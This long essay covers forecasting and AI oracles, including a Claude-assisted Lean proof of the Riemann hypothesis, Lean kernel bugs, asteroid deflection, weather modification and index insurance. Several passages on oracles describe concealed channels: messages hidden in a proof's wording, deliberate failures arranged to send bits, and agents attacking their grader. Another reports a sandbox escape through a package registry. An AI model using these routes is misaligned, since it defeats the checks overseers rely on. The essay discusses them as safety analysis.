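Alice's example of a useful question is whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it implies that the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, the machine-written draft in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge acknowledged that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

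Mathematicians thus came to trust the verdict before any of them had understood the whole proof, much as in Alice's design. The same proof covers the broader generalized Riemann hypothesis, which many theorems in number theory had assumed, so the verdict alone, a single bit, made all of those theorems unconditional at once.

Bob could reply that the hypothesis has no immediate practical applications, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes. The same article quotes the mathematician Hector Pasten, who hopes that a proof will complete a partial dictionary between different branches of mathematics. But Pasten is talking about a proof that people understand, and they can't understand it without reading it, so thermite would destroy most of what he wants.

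### Checkers and judges

Mathematicians used to rely entirely on human judges to check proofs. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, twelve referees studied it for four years and said they were 99 percent sure the proof was correct. In 2003, Hales began a project to have a computer check every step, and it finished in 2014.

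Judges can also accept a proof because of who wrote it or who else accepts it. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard complained in Vice's *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong* that mathematicians often accept a long argument because its "elders" have approved it. AI adds to this problem because it can produce convincing arguments quickly. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), the Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians about AI, lists unreliable but convincing-looking proofs among its main concerns. An oracle rewarded whenever a human judge approves its proof could gain by learning what impresses the judge.

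Lean leaves much less room for persuasion. A large outer program translates what the author wrote into a very simple logical language, and a small inner program, the *kernel*, checks each step against fixed rules. The author's reputation and writing style don't affect the check. But a person still has to make sure that the theorem in the file is the intended one. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that an author can give the name "TheRiemannHypothesis" to a different, complicated statement, or quietly redefine the whole numbers. Lecture notes from MIT call this *specification risk* and leave it to humans.

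AI systems that can run programs have further ways to cheat. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested how many conjectures about number sequences AI agents could prove. The agents could have tampered with the Lean software or the file containing the conjecture, so the organizers kept their own copy of each statement and rechecked every proof with a fresh kernel. They still had to trust the kernel, their checking program, and the barrier around the agents' computer.

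The kernel has had faults too. In July 2026, Lean's developers released two fixes within a week for bugs that could make it accept a proof of anything. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits a person working with an OpenAI model with finding one of them. The other was more serious because it also affected the recommended method for checking untrusted proofs, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). That bug let a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, get past the kernel. The disproof also passed a week-old version of the main independent checker because that version had a different bug, according to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*.

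The checks on the Riemann proof addressed each of these weaknesses. The formal statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it the year before, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could choose convenient wording. Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard had published four questions for judging any such proof: whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

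Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false result. The checks ran on an inert copy of the files, so any malicious code hidden in the originals could not run. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

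Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in another. The Collatz case shows that someone searching for bugs can sometimes find one in each version, but every additional checker makes this harder.

### Whether it is true and when somebody proves it

The Riemann hypothesis was as true in 1859 as it is now, but the date of its proof depended on what people and AI companies chose to work on. International Business Times reports that many experts had spent little time on it because they saw no clear path to a solution. A widely believed forecast that nobody would prove it for a century could have kept more of them away, making the forecast more likely to come true. A forecast of a proof within a year might have attracted mathematicians and computing power, or discouraged people who expected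 a rival to finish first.

Some evidence suggests that expectations matter in this way. In his announcement, Alpöge wrote that OpenAI's earlier work had shown him that Navier–Stokes, the problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, "was going to fall". In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution hours after Tristan Buckmaster posted about his progress with Alpöge, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Alpöge doesn't say that this expectation led him to the problem, and it came from results rather than a forecast. But a respected forecast could give many people the same expectation.

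The settlement rule also matters here. Alpöge found the Riemann proof late on November 15 and announced it on November 20, after asking Anthropic's chief executive if he could. The company was about to make news with its stock market debut, so a contract on the announcement date would have depended partly on the company's publicity plans. A contract on the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize for a solution would depend on editors and committees too, because the institute requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

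The date a conjecture is settled can matter even to a forecaster who predicts only whether it is true. Suppose an oracle gets a Brier penalty for each conjecture that mathematicians settle and none for those they leave open. It is 99 percent sure of one conjecture and 50 percent sure of another, so honest forecasts have expected penalties of about 0.01 and 0.25. If mathematicians have time for only one of them, the oracle benefits from making the second look hopeless to settle. It can influence which conjecture counts toward its score, even though it can't change whether either is true.

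### What a proof can carry besides its verdict

Checking a proof shows whether it is valid, but not why the author chose it over other valid ones. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* gives the example of a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis that also contains an encoded threat, which tricks readers into giving the AI more influence.

A long proof leaves plenty of room for such a message. Alpöge's files total about 239 million bytes, or 1.9 billion bits. Most of that can't be changed without breaking the proof. But if an author could choose freely between two equally good versions of one line in a thousand, those choices could encode 17,000 bits, or about 2,100 characters of plain text.

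In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants above all to escape, and could write at least one message that would lead people to release it. Their *low-bandwidth oracle* can choose only from a list of answers that people have judged safe, such as "yes" and "no". It would still want to escape, but none of its permitted answers would achieve that. People could build a longer list by estimating the length of the shortest message that could manipulate a person and allowing only shorter ones, but nobody knows how to make that estimate.

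Since people read an oracle's answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose correct answers don't depend on whether they are known. Mathematical questions always meet this condition. It can also be enough that the oracle's answer would have been correct if nobody had read it. If an oracle names the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy it and push it higher, but it would have risen most anyway. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely answer makes it likely.

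Splitting a long answer into short ones can defeat a limit on message length. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine people who trust any message of up to five bits but need a ten-bit answer, one of 1,024 possibilities. These people ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If nobody can check the first half before seeing the second, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. People can often avoid this in mathematics by splitting a problem into smaller theorems and checking each separately.

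Even an oracle that outputs only verdicts can send a message by failing on purpose. Kang and Kim report that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 719 manuscripts of its results in October 2026. A model that could prove 700 theorems could leave some unproved in a chosen pattern to send up to 700 bits, enough for 87 characters. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* suggests rewarding the AI for success and punishing it for failure, so that it proves whatever it can. This works only if the AI prefers the reward to sending the message.

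People also choose their next question after reading the last answer, so a system rewarded for every theorem it proves might start with results that draw mathematicians into an area where it finds proofs easily. It could then influence which theorems it is asked to prove, even though it can't change whether they are true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore insist that the oracle maximize only its reward for the current question. Alice's rule that people fix the theorems in advance also prevents this influence, as long as they don't draw up a new list after seeing the results.

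### Is mathematics a safe domain for an oracle?

The claim that mathematics is safe rests on several premises, some much stronger than others. The strongest is that an oracle can't change the right answer to a mathematical question, except when the question is about the oracle itself. "Will this program answer no to this question?" is a mathematical question about a piece of code, but the program is wrong whether it answers yes or no. People can avoid asking such a question directly, but they might not notice it inside a question about a larger system that contains a copy of the oracle.

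An oracle may be able to earn its reward without being right. In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents on hacking tasks in a *sandbox*, a computer environment meant to be isolated from the outside world. Most of them cheated to get the answers, and Kang and Kim write that the agents' first target was the program that graded them. About 700 agents then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Those tasks were not mathematical, but a proof checker is also a grading program, and a capable system might find it easier to attack the checker than to prove a hard theorem. A good defense is to run the checker on a separate machine that receives only an inert copy of the proof.

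The weakest premise is that true answers are harmless. *Risks and mitigation strategies*, an analysis of how to confine oracles, acknowledges that their answers might be dangerous in themselves. For example, the widely used RSA cipher relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. Whether an ordinary computer can do this quickly is a mathematical fact that no forecast can change. But if an oracle printed a fast method, anybody who read it could decrypt private messages and forge digital signatures. Even a bare "yes, a fast method exists" could encourage criminals to search for one. The kind of proof that Klaus and colleagues produce doesn't protect against this, because it shows that code matches its specification, not how hard the cipher is to break.

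Like the false earthquake alarm at the resort, such an answer could do harm even though its target is isolated. But the answer would be true, so people still have to decide which true answers to publish.

Finally, mathematics has to be useful enough to justify the restriction. Bob's doubts now look too strong, since engineers can use proofs to protect real systems. For example, an engineer could ask an oracle to prove that no program will escape from a sandbox. Kang and Kim explain that such a proof usually relies on a property that is true at the start, remains true after every step and rules out an escape, so it covers every run without testing each one. But the proof applies only to the mathematical description of the sandbox. The agents in July got out through a package registry, a source of software downloads with a limited internet connection. If the description had left out the registry,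 a valid proof would not have prevented their escape.

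## Whether any quantity stays isolated from a powerful, trusted predictor

No invention can change a digit of pi, but inventions could change many other quantities that are isolated today. An argument that a powerful, trusted predictor would leave no important future quantity isolated has three premises:

1. People change what they do when they hear a forecast they trust.
2. With enough capability, people can change any physical quantity in their future.
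3. A forecast about something people care about gives them a reason to change it.

When people respond to a forecast with one kind of action, its slope is the product of two factors:

slope = change in action per unit of forecast × change in outcome per unit of action

Trust and motive raise the first factor, and capability raises the second. If either factor is zero, the target is isolated, however large the other is. The argument therefore works only for a target that the audience's response can affect, which rules out a hurricane's winds.

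### An asteroid whose odds kept changing

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, which is about 60 meters across, in December 2024. Its chance of hitting Earth on December 22, 2032, soon reached 3.1 percent, the highest NASA had recorded for an object of that size or larger. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the chance then fell to 1.5 percent in a day and to 0.004 percent within a week. Meanwhile, the chance of a collision with the Moon rose from 0.8 to 1.7 percent. It later reached 4.3 percent, before James Webb Space Telescope observations in February 2026 ruled out a collision.

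The forecasts changed what people did but not the asteroid's path, though someone who saw only these numbers might suspect otherwise. Space agencies must formally notify the public when the chance of an impact reaches 1 percent, according to CBS News, and the risk prompted astronomers to study the asteroid closely. Observing an asteroid doesn't move it, and NASA (2026) explains that the last change in the odds came from better precision, not from a change in the asteroid's path.

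The arithmetic shows how the odds of an impact can rise and then collapse without any feedback. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) describes where the asteroid will cross a line through the Earth's center. Before the 2026 observations, the best estimate was 269,000 kilometers from the center, with a standard deviation of 23,000. The asteroid would hit the Moon if it crossed between 257,870 and 260,500 kilometers. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of an impact is about 4.2 percent, close to the official figure.

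Halving the uncertainty without moving the estimate would have raised the chance of a lunar impact to 6.3 percent, because the Moon would have filled more of the remaining range. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) gave the same explanation when the odds of hitting Earth were rising. But the new observations did move the estimate, to 280,610 kilometers, and cut the standard deviation to 720 kilometers, which left the Moon about 28 standard deviations away.

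### Moving an asteroid

People can now move asteroids slightly. In September 2022, NASA's DART mission crashed a 570-kilogram spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 meters wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. NASA aimed to shorten that orbit by 73 seconds, according to Science News Explores' *NASA's DART spacecraft changed 2 asteroids' orbit around the sun*. The crash shortened it by 33 minutes.

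The spacecraft's crash also slowed the asteroid pair's motion around the Sun by 11.7 micrometers per second, the first time anyone had measured a human-caused change in such an orbit. *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection* (2026) estimates that debris thrown off by the crash doubled the spacecraft's own push. The change adds up to about 370 meters a year, according to Scientific American's *NASA changed an asteroid's orbital path around the sun*.

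The impact's exact effects were harder to predict than their direction. Hera, a European spacecraft, reached the asteroids in 2026 to study the damage. Sabina Raducan, a scientist on the mission, said in Business Today's *NASA's asteroid crash test left a crater* that the crater is almost as large as Dimorphos. Dimorphos used to keep the same face toward Didymos but now tumbles chaotically. Hera's measurement of Dimorphos's mass should help engineers predict what another impact would do, which would make asteroids easier to steer.

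*Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues, 2025) describes what agencies could have done if the asteroid had been heading for the Moon. The agencies would have had a reason to act, because debris from the collision could have increased the number of tiny meteoroids near Earth up to a thousandfold for a few days, endangering astronauts and satellites.

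A push in November 2028 would have needed to change the asteroid's speed by at most 0.22 centimeters per second. Fifty days before the collision, the same deflection could have required a change of 310 centimeters per second, about 1,400 times as much. A hard push can break an asteroid into pieces that stay on a dangerous course. As a rule of thumb, Barbee and colleagues limit the change in speed to a tenth of the asteroid's escape velocity, the speed debris needs to leave its surface for good. For an asteroid of the median estimated mass, that limit is 0.34 centimeters per second.

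By their formula, an impact with DART's momentum, doubled by the recoil from ejected debris, would change the asteroid's speed by about 2.9 centimeters per second. That is nearly nine times the limit, but less than a tenth of the 34 centimeters per second they recommend for breaking the asteroid into small, widely scattered fragments. They concluded that deflecting the asteroid was impractical but destroying it was possible, with launches between April 2030 and April 2032 for heavy impactors, or between late 2029 and late 2031 for nuclear devices.

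A forecast in 2026 that the asteroid would hit the Moon could have led people to prevent the collision, but one issued a week beforehand would have come too late for any of these missions.

In Harel's thought experiment, a physicist announces that an asteroid will hit Earth in 100 days. No existing technology can stop it, but the announcement drives a brilliant engineer to invent one that does. Even a forecast this late might prevent an impact, though the figures for 2024 YR4 show how quickly stopping an asteroid gets harder as the date approaches.

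The example also shows that the premise about capability is ambiguous. If "enough capability" includes machines nobody has invented, the premise is nearly true by definition. The relevant capability is what the actual audience can do in time, and the chance that they will invent such a machine by then is often very small.

### Changing the weather

People tried to change the weather long before they tried to move asteroids. In October 1947, researchers from General Electric and the US military dropped dry ice into a hurricane that was moving away from the American coast. The storm turned around and struck near Savannah, Georgia. Some people blamed the experiment, but later analysis suggested that the storm had begun to turn before the aircraft reached it.

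From 1962 to 1983, the US government's Project Stormfury tried to weaken hurricanes by *seeding* them, which means releasing particles that make water droplets in a cloud freeze. Researchers hoped this would form a wider ring of cloud around the eye and slow the strongest winds. Aircraft seeded Hurricane Debbie on two days in 1969, and its winds dropped by about 30 percent on one of them. But researchers later found that many hurricanes form such a ring naturally, and that hurricanes contain too little liquid water below freezing for seeding to have much effect.

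Seeding works better on some winter clouds. In a 2017 experiment in Idaho, radar showed snow forming in lines that matched the seeding aircraft's path. The amounts were modest, but they mean that the rain on a valley over the next two days, an earlier example of an isolated target, is isolated only where nobody seeds clouds, because pilots who seed them use forecasts of suitable clouds to decide when to fly.

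The mathematician John von Neumann helped start computer weather forecasting. The physicist Freeman Dyson recalled him saying around 1950 that people would predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones. Small disturbances die away in a stable process but grow in an unstable one, so von Neumann thought a few aircraft could change the weather however people wanted if a computer calculated where to send them.

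In the early 2000s, the meteorologist Ross Hoffman and his colleagues tested this idea in simulations of Hurricane Iniki, which had struck the Hawaiian island of Kauai in 1992. They adapted a method that weather services use to fit their models to observations, using it to search for changes in the starting conditions that would move the storm away from the island. They found some, but no existing machine could make those changes over such a large area.

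In 2022, Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun used a much simpler chaotic model whose state keeps switching between two regions. They made short forecasts and nudged the state slightly whenever a forecast showed it was about to switch, which kept it in one region. Nobody can yet steer a hurricane, but a Japanese government program aims to control extreme weather by 2050.

### Influence that nobody can aim

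In a physical sense, every forecast changes the weather weeks later, because the atmosphere is *chaotic*, meaning that tiny differences in its present state grow into large ones. Reading a forecast aloud moves a little air, and some weeks later the pattern of storms will differ from what it would have been if the reader had stayed silent.

A simplified model shows why this influence may be useless. The state of the weather is a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.4718 followed by many more digits. Each day, the first digit after the decimal point drops out and the others move one place left. A day is stormy if the first digit is 5 or more, and calm otherwise.

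The weather in 20 days therefore depends on today's twenty-first digit. Suppose that announcing a storm adds 5 to that digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum, while announcing calm leaves it alone. Announcing a storm then always reverses the outcome, since a 3 becomes an 8 and an 8 becomes a 3. But if the best instruments read only ten digits, nobody knows whether the announcement will turn calm into a storm or a storm into calm, and the chance of a storm is 50 percent after either announcement.

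Whether a target counts as isolated depends on how we define its probabilities. Almost all weather more than a few weeks ahead is reflexive if its probabilities depend on the exact state of every molecule, but isolated if they depend only on what anyone could know. The second definition is the right one for judging whether a forecaster can gain by steering, because that requires *steerable influence*, meaning influence whose direction somebody can foresee and use.

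A better predictor could let people steer some outcomes that they can already affect but not control. In the model, an operator who can measure to ten digits can choose the weather seven days ahead by changing the eighth digit, or nine days ahead by changing the tenth. Each extra day requires measurements ten times as precise but a push only a tenth as large.

Two things make this difficult in the real atmosphere. First, errors in small swirls of air grow faster than errors in large storms, so each improvement in measurement adds less forecasting time than the last. Estimates of the limit for day-to-day weather are often around two or three weeks, though some experiments with AI models suggest it may be longer. Second, billions of people, along with every animal and engine, keep adding disturbances of their own, and a predictor aiming at a storm two months away would have to foresee those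 too.

An operator with aircraft can avoid the second problem by watching the weather and correcting its course, as Miyoshi and Sun did in their model. An oracle AI that only issues forecasts could in principle choose between two equally accurate wordings based on which would lead to calmer weather two months later, but it would have to work out how the movements of everyone who read each wording would affect the air. Steering a storm this way is much less plausible than persuading people to seed a cloud.

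### A machine that does the opposite

Even a predictor with unlimited computing power would fail in some cases. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green one. The box receives a prediction of which light it will flash, then flashes the other. Such a *counterpredictive device* is easy to build, and a software version takes only a few lines of code.

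In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the position and motion of everything in the universe, and could therefore calculate the entire future. If those laws and the present state of the universe fix what the box will do, the intelligence should be able to predict it. But if the intelligence has to tell the box its prediction, the prediction will be wrong whichever color it names.

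A faster computer doesn't help, because the box responds only after it receives the prediction. An observer who says nothing to the box can easily predict the flash by learning what the first predictor will say. The first predictor has difficulty because its own answer helps cause the flash. Ismael calls this an interference effect.

She also argues that no predictor inside the world could have the knowledge Laplace imagined. However many facts it collects, they determine the future only if nothing else exists that could interfere, and collecting more facts can't establish that. According to the theory of relativity, tomorrow's events can also depend on influences from so far away that no signal from them could have reached the predictor today. A universe can therefore follow strict laws without containing anything that could predict all of it.

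One counterpredictive device is enough to prove that a predictor that has to reveal its forecasts can't be right about everything. But the device makes only what it controls reflexive, which in this case is the light. Connecting it to a floodgate would make the level of the reservoir reflexive too, but connecting it to a tide gauge would not affect the tide.

Ismael accepts that interference effects hardly matter for many predictions, such as those about tides, the evolution of the universe and the winner of an Oscar. The Oscar example may not hold for a trusted predictor, because voters can read its forecast. Some might abandon their favorite if the predictor gave it no chance.

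### When people have a reason to act

A forecast can give people a strong reason to act without leading them to do so. *2019 PDC Mitigation Mission Options* (Barbee, Chodas and colleagues, 2019) describes part of a planning exercise about an imaginary asteroid. In the exercise, three spacecraft hit the asteroid and accidentally broke it apart. The participants believed the forecast and could also have used nuclear devices, but they argued about them for so long that nobody launched any.

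People may also want to move a target in opposite directions. If a forecast of a dry summer led farmers to pay for cloud seeding and hotel owners to pay to have the seeding stopped, rainfall might barely change.

People may act on a quantity they don't otherwise care about in order to make a forecast of it false. Harel calls such reactions "vicious." In his example, a government economist sets the price of wheat and predicts how much farmers will grow at that price. The farmers want a higher price, so they grow less than is profitable. The resulting shortage discredits the economist, and the government may raise the price.

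Harel models forecasting as a game in which the forecaster moves first and somebody who can set the outcome moves second. The second player can always choose a value that differs from the forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani knew of such cases but thought they had little practical importance. Harel suggests that firms may create shortages this way to escape price controls, though he admits that there are other explanations for the shortages and that firms would hide the practice.

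Nobody has much reason to change the number of pigeons in a town square at noon tomorrow, but if a famous predictor announces that there will be exactly 83, somebody may bring bread to prove it wrong. The more people trust a predictor, the more attention its mistakes attract, so a forecast alone can make an unimportant target worth changing. Even if such reactions are rare, they mean that a target's unimportance gives it less protection from the effects of a forecast.

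### What stays isolated

Some future events are isolated from forecasts no matter how capable people are. Nothing travels faster than light, which takes a little over eight minutes to get from Earth to the Sun. A forecast issued on Earth therefore can't affect whether the Sun produces a flare in the next eight minutes. Light from a flare takes another eight minutes to reach Earth, so any flare that people will see in the next sixteen minutes is isolated. For a star 1,000 light-years away, a forecast can't have any effect for 1,000 years. This is the lead-time rule with a delay that no technology can shorten, so the premise about capability is false as stated.

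Other targets rely on weaker protection. The table lists the main kinds.

| What keeps the target isolated | Example | What could end the isolation |
|---|---|---|
| It has already happened or is a mathematical truth | A town's population last week | Nothing |
| No signal can reach it in time | A solar flare in the next eight minutes | Nothing |
| Nobody has the power to change it | The date of an eclipse in 2100 | Far more powerful machines |
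| Nobody can aim their influence | Rain in a city on a given day two months ahead | Better measurement, prediction and control |
| Nobody wants to change it | Pigeons in a town square tomorrow | A bet, a grudge or a famous forecast |

A quantity can be very well protected from a forecast's influence because people have too little power to change it. An impact with the same momentum as DART's would slow or speed up the Moon so little that it would be out of place by about a millionth of a meter after a century. A forecast of an eclipse in 2100 is therefore isolated for practical purposes, although no law of nature forbids moving the Moon.

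### How trust and power shrink the list

Trust mainly affects targets that people can already change. Rubi and Johannes consider a highly trusted oracle that predicts the stock market. People buy when it predicts a rise and sell when it predicts a fall, so prices move as predicted. They point to a similar risk in real prediction markets on whether a named person will find a romantic partner. A low price might make people who would otherwise have got in touch suspect a hidden flaw and decide not to.

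If people trust an oracle enough, it may have several correct answers to choose from. Ismael describes the extreme case, in which people ask an oracle what answer it is about to display. Any answer it displays will be correct, so it can choose the one whose effects it prefers.

Trust in a forecast can't change some targets unless people also have the power to act on them. Before spacecraft, everyone on Earth could have believed a forecast of an asteroid impact without changing the asteroid's path. Now only the few people who control the rockets would need to believe it for the path to change. For such a target, the public's trust may matter less than one space agency's.

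When trust and power grow together, their effects multiply. If a forecast's slope is 0.1, and then twice as many people act on it and each action has twice the effect, the slope becomes 0.4. In the earlier example with a fixed point of 70 percent, that raises the error in the best-scoring report from 2.25 to 18 percentage points. A predictor that was nearly honest when few people relied on it could therefore become much less honest as it gained trust and power, even under the same scoring rule.

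Better predictions can also increase people's power. A predictor that can find where a small push would turn a hurricane makes it easier to turn the hurricane. Rubi and Johannes worry about where this leads when a system is rewarded only for accuracy. They suggest that, because life is fairly chaotic, the most predictable worlds might be ones where all humans are dead or controlled by a hostile AI.

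However, power can also make a target more isolated. A forecast of cold weather may lead people to turn up their heaters, so the temperature in their homes depends on the forecast. If they install a good thermostat and leave it at 20 degrees, the temperature will be about 20 whatever the forecast. Von Neumann's unstable processes could also become isolated if the people controlling them kept to a fixed goal. A forecast would then affect the outcome only if it led somebody to change the goal.

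## What is lost by forecasting an isolated quantity instead

A weather service that wants a target it can't influence can forecast a hurricane's wind instead of its death toll, but most people who use the forecast care more about the deaths.

Insurers have faced a similar choice for decades. An ordinary policy pays for what the customer loses, so a farmer with full cover has less reason to weed or spray, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. It resembles the feedback on a reflexive target, because selling the policy changes what the farmer does and therefore the loss. Clarke (2011), in *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance*, lists moral hazard and the cost of assessing losses among the reasons ordinary crop insurance proved too expensive to sustain.

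*Index insurance*, also called *parametric* insurance, pays according to a measurement that the customer can't change, such as rainfall or wind speed. A farmer insured this way still has every reason to protect the crop, and nobody has to inspect the field, but the payment may not match the loss.

### A hundred harvests

*Basis risk* is the risk that comes from the gap between the quantity people measure and the one they care about. Jensen, Barrett and Mude (2014), in *Basis Risk and the Welfare Gains from Index Insurance*, express it as the variance of the difference between a customer's loss L and the index I, here the amount the policy pays:

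Var(L − I) = Var(L) + Var(I) − 2Cov(L, I)

The covariance, Cov(L, I), measures how closely losses (L) and payments (I) rise and fall together. The policy makes the customer's income steadier only if Var(I) is less than twice the covariance. If Var(I) is greater than that, the policy makes income more variable.

Suppose a farmer's next hundred harvests turn out like this:

| | Low rainfall | Enough rainfall |
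|---|---|---|
| Crop fails | 14 years | 6 years |
| Crop succeeds | 6 years | 74 years |

The farmer earns $1,000 when the crop succeeds and $500 when it fails. A policy that pays $500 in every year of low rainfall costs $100 a year, its average payment. The farmer ends up with $900 in 88 of the hundred years. In six years the policy pays despite a good harvest, and the farmer has $1,400. In the other six, pests or hail destroy the crop, the policy pays nothing, and the farmer has $400, which is $100 less than without insurance. The variance of the farmer's income falls by only a quarter.

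An ordinary policy at the same price would leave the farmer with $900 every year, as long as the farmer took the same care. If the farmer stopped spraying and the crop failed 30 times instead of 20, the insurer would have to charge $150.

By the same numbers, someone who knew each year's rainfall in advance would put the chance of crop failure at 70 percent in dry years and 7.5 percent in the others. Their average Brier penalty for predicting crop failure would fall from 0.16 to about 0.10, so even a perfect rainfall forecast would leave about three fifths of the uncertainty about the crop.

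### One bond and two hurricanes

Jamaica's government insures itself against hurricanes partly through *catastrophe bonds*. Investors in such a bond earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The World Bank (2024) arranged one that provided $150 million of cover for the 2024 to 2027 hurricane seasons.

The bond's rules divide the island and the sea around it into 19 boxes, according to *Insights Financial Protection* (2024), an analysis by CVF-V20, a group of countries vulnerable to climate change. Each box has a threshold for a storm's central pressure, and stronger storms have lower pressure. If the storm's center crosses a box with a pressure at or below that box's threshold, Jamaica receives 30 to 100 percent of the money, depending on how low the pressure is.

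In July 2024, Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica and caused about $200 million in damage and losses, but the country's catastrophe bond paid nothing. Artemis found in an early analysis, *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*, that Beryl had crossed two boxes with payout thresholds of 950 and 940 millibars. Its pressure near the coast was 959 millibars and rising. Meenan calculates in *Hurricane Beryl* that Jamaica would have received at least $45 million if the storm had passed 15 kilometers farther north or its pressure had been 10 millibars lower.

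When Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025, the same bond paid the full $150 million. The World Bank (2025) explains that an outside company determined the payment from the storm's path and central pressure, as reported by the National Hurricane Center. This meant that nobody had to add up the damage first. The company confirmed the payment nine days after landfall, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026).

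Critics saw Beryl as evidence that the trigger was too strict. Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica's World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024) points out that hurricanes in 2021 and 2022 also did considerable damage without triggering an earlier bond. Meenan replies that Beryl was not a case of basis risk. The bond's designers expected it to pay about once in 42 years, but Beryl was only about the fifth most costly storm in 25 years relative to the size of the economy. Jamaica also had enough money from other sources, including $26.9 million from a regional insurance pool and a $207 million line of credit.

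Meenan's comparison is rough, as he acknowledges, because it relies on few storms and ignores changes in the island's vulnerability. But he is right that the bond has to be judged against the losses Jamaica wanted it to cover. If the government wanted money only for rare disasters, paying nothing for Beryl was correct. Even then, because of the threshold, a track 15 kilometers farther north would have raised the payment from zero to at least $45 million, while the damage would probably have grown more gradually.

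In return, Jamaica can strengthen roofs and evacuate towns without reducing its payout, because neither changes the pressure inside a hurricane. The government evidently still thinks the exchange is worthwhile, since in May 2026 the World Bank (2026) replaced the bond with a $200 million one that also depends on a storm's path and pressure.

### How much risk an index left to herders

Livestock insurance in the Marsabit district of northern Kenya gives better evidence than two storms of how closely an index generally follows losses, because researchers there recorded the losses of individual households. Insurers began selling the policy in January 2010. Satellites measure how green the pasture is, and a formula converts the readings into the share of animals likely to die in each area. The policy pays when that share exceeds 15 percent.

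Jensen and colleagues compared the index with the losses of 736 households over eight seasons. Full cover removed about 63 percent of the risk from severe losses shared across an area, as in a drought. But it left households with about 69 percent of their total risk from severe losses, because most of that risk came from misfortunes that struck individual herds. In 32 comparisons of an area's predicted and actual losses, the index also wrongly indicated severe losses eight times and missed them four times.

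Even so, Jensen and colleagues estimate that most households would benefit from the insurance at its full commercial price. Insurers have since extended it to millions of herders, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Long-term Effects of Index-Based Livestock Insurance*.

An insurer could reduce the gap by calculating the index for smaller areas. Losses shared across a locality made up more than twice as much of a household's risk as losses shared across the whole region. However, Jensen and colleagues warn that smaller areas can bring back moral hazard. If each area contained only one herd and the insurer measured that herd's losses, the policy would be ordinary insurance.

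### Why many farmers don't buy

*How Basis Risk and Spatiotemporal Adverse Selection Influence Demand for Index Insurance* (Jensen, Mude and Barrett, 2016), a second study of the same herders, found that those with more basis risk were less likely to buy. A household whose basis risk was one standard deviation above average was about two percentage points less likely to buy. The researchers had chosen some households at random to play a game that explained the policy. Basis risk was closely related to demand among these households but hardly at all among the others. Since the researchers could not assign basis risk at random, they don't claim that it caused the lower demand. Price explained more of the variation in purchases than basis risk did.

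Clarke argues that refusing index insurance can be sensible. A very cautious farmer worries most about the worst case, and index insurance makes that case worse, as in the six years when the farmer in the example had only $400. Clarke cites trials in two Indian states in which only 5 to 10 percent of households bought rainfall cover, although people overwhelmingly named rainfall as their most important risk. Other economists had blamed poor understanding or a lack of cash for the low demand, especially because the most cautious farmers bought least.

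He tested the idea on maize insurance in an unnamed developing country, using 261 records of yields and the payments the policies would have made. Low yields should bring high payments, so an ideal policy would have a correlation between yields and payments close to −1. The average was −0.16, and five of the 13 worst harvests would have brought no payment.

Payments averaged 29.7 percent of the maximum payment overall and 52 percent after the worst harvests. A premium more than 1.75 times the average payment would therefore exceed what farmers could expect to get back even after the worst harvests, so no farmer who dislikes risk should buy at that price. Seven unsubsidized policies in India cost between 1.75 and 5.26 times their expected payments. Whether Indian farmers should have refused them depends on whether those policies followed yields as loosely as the ones Clarke studied.

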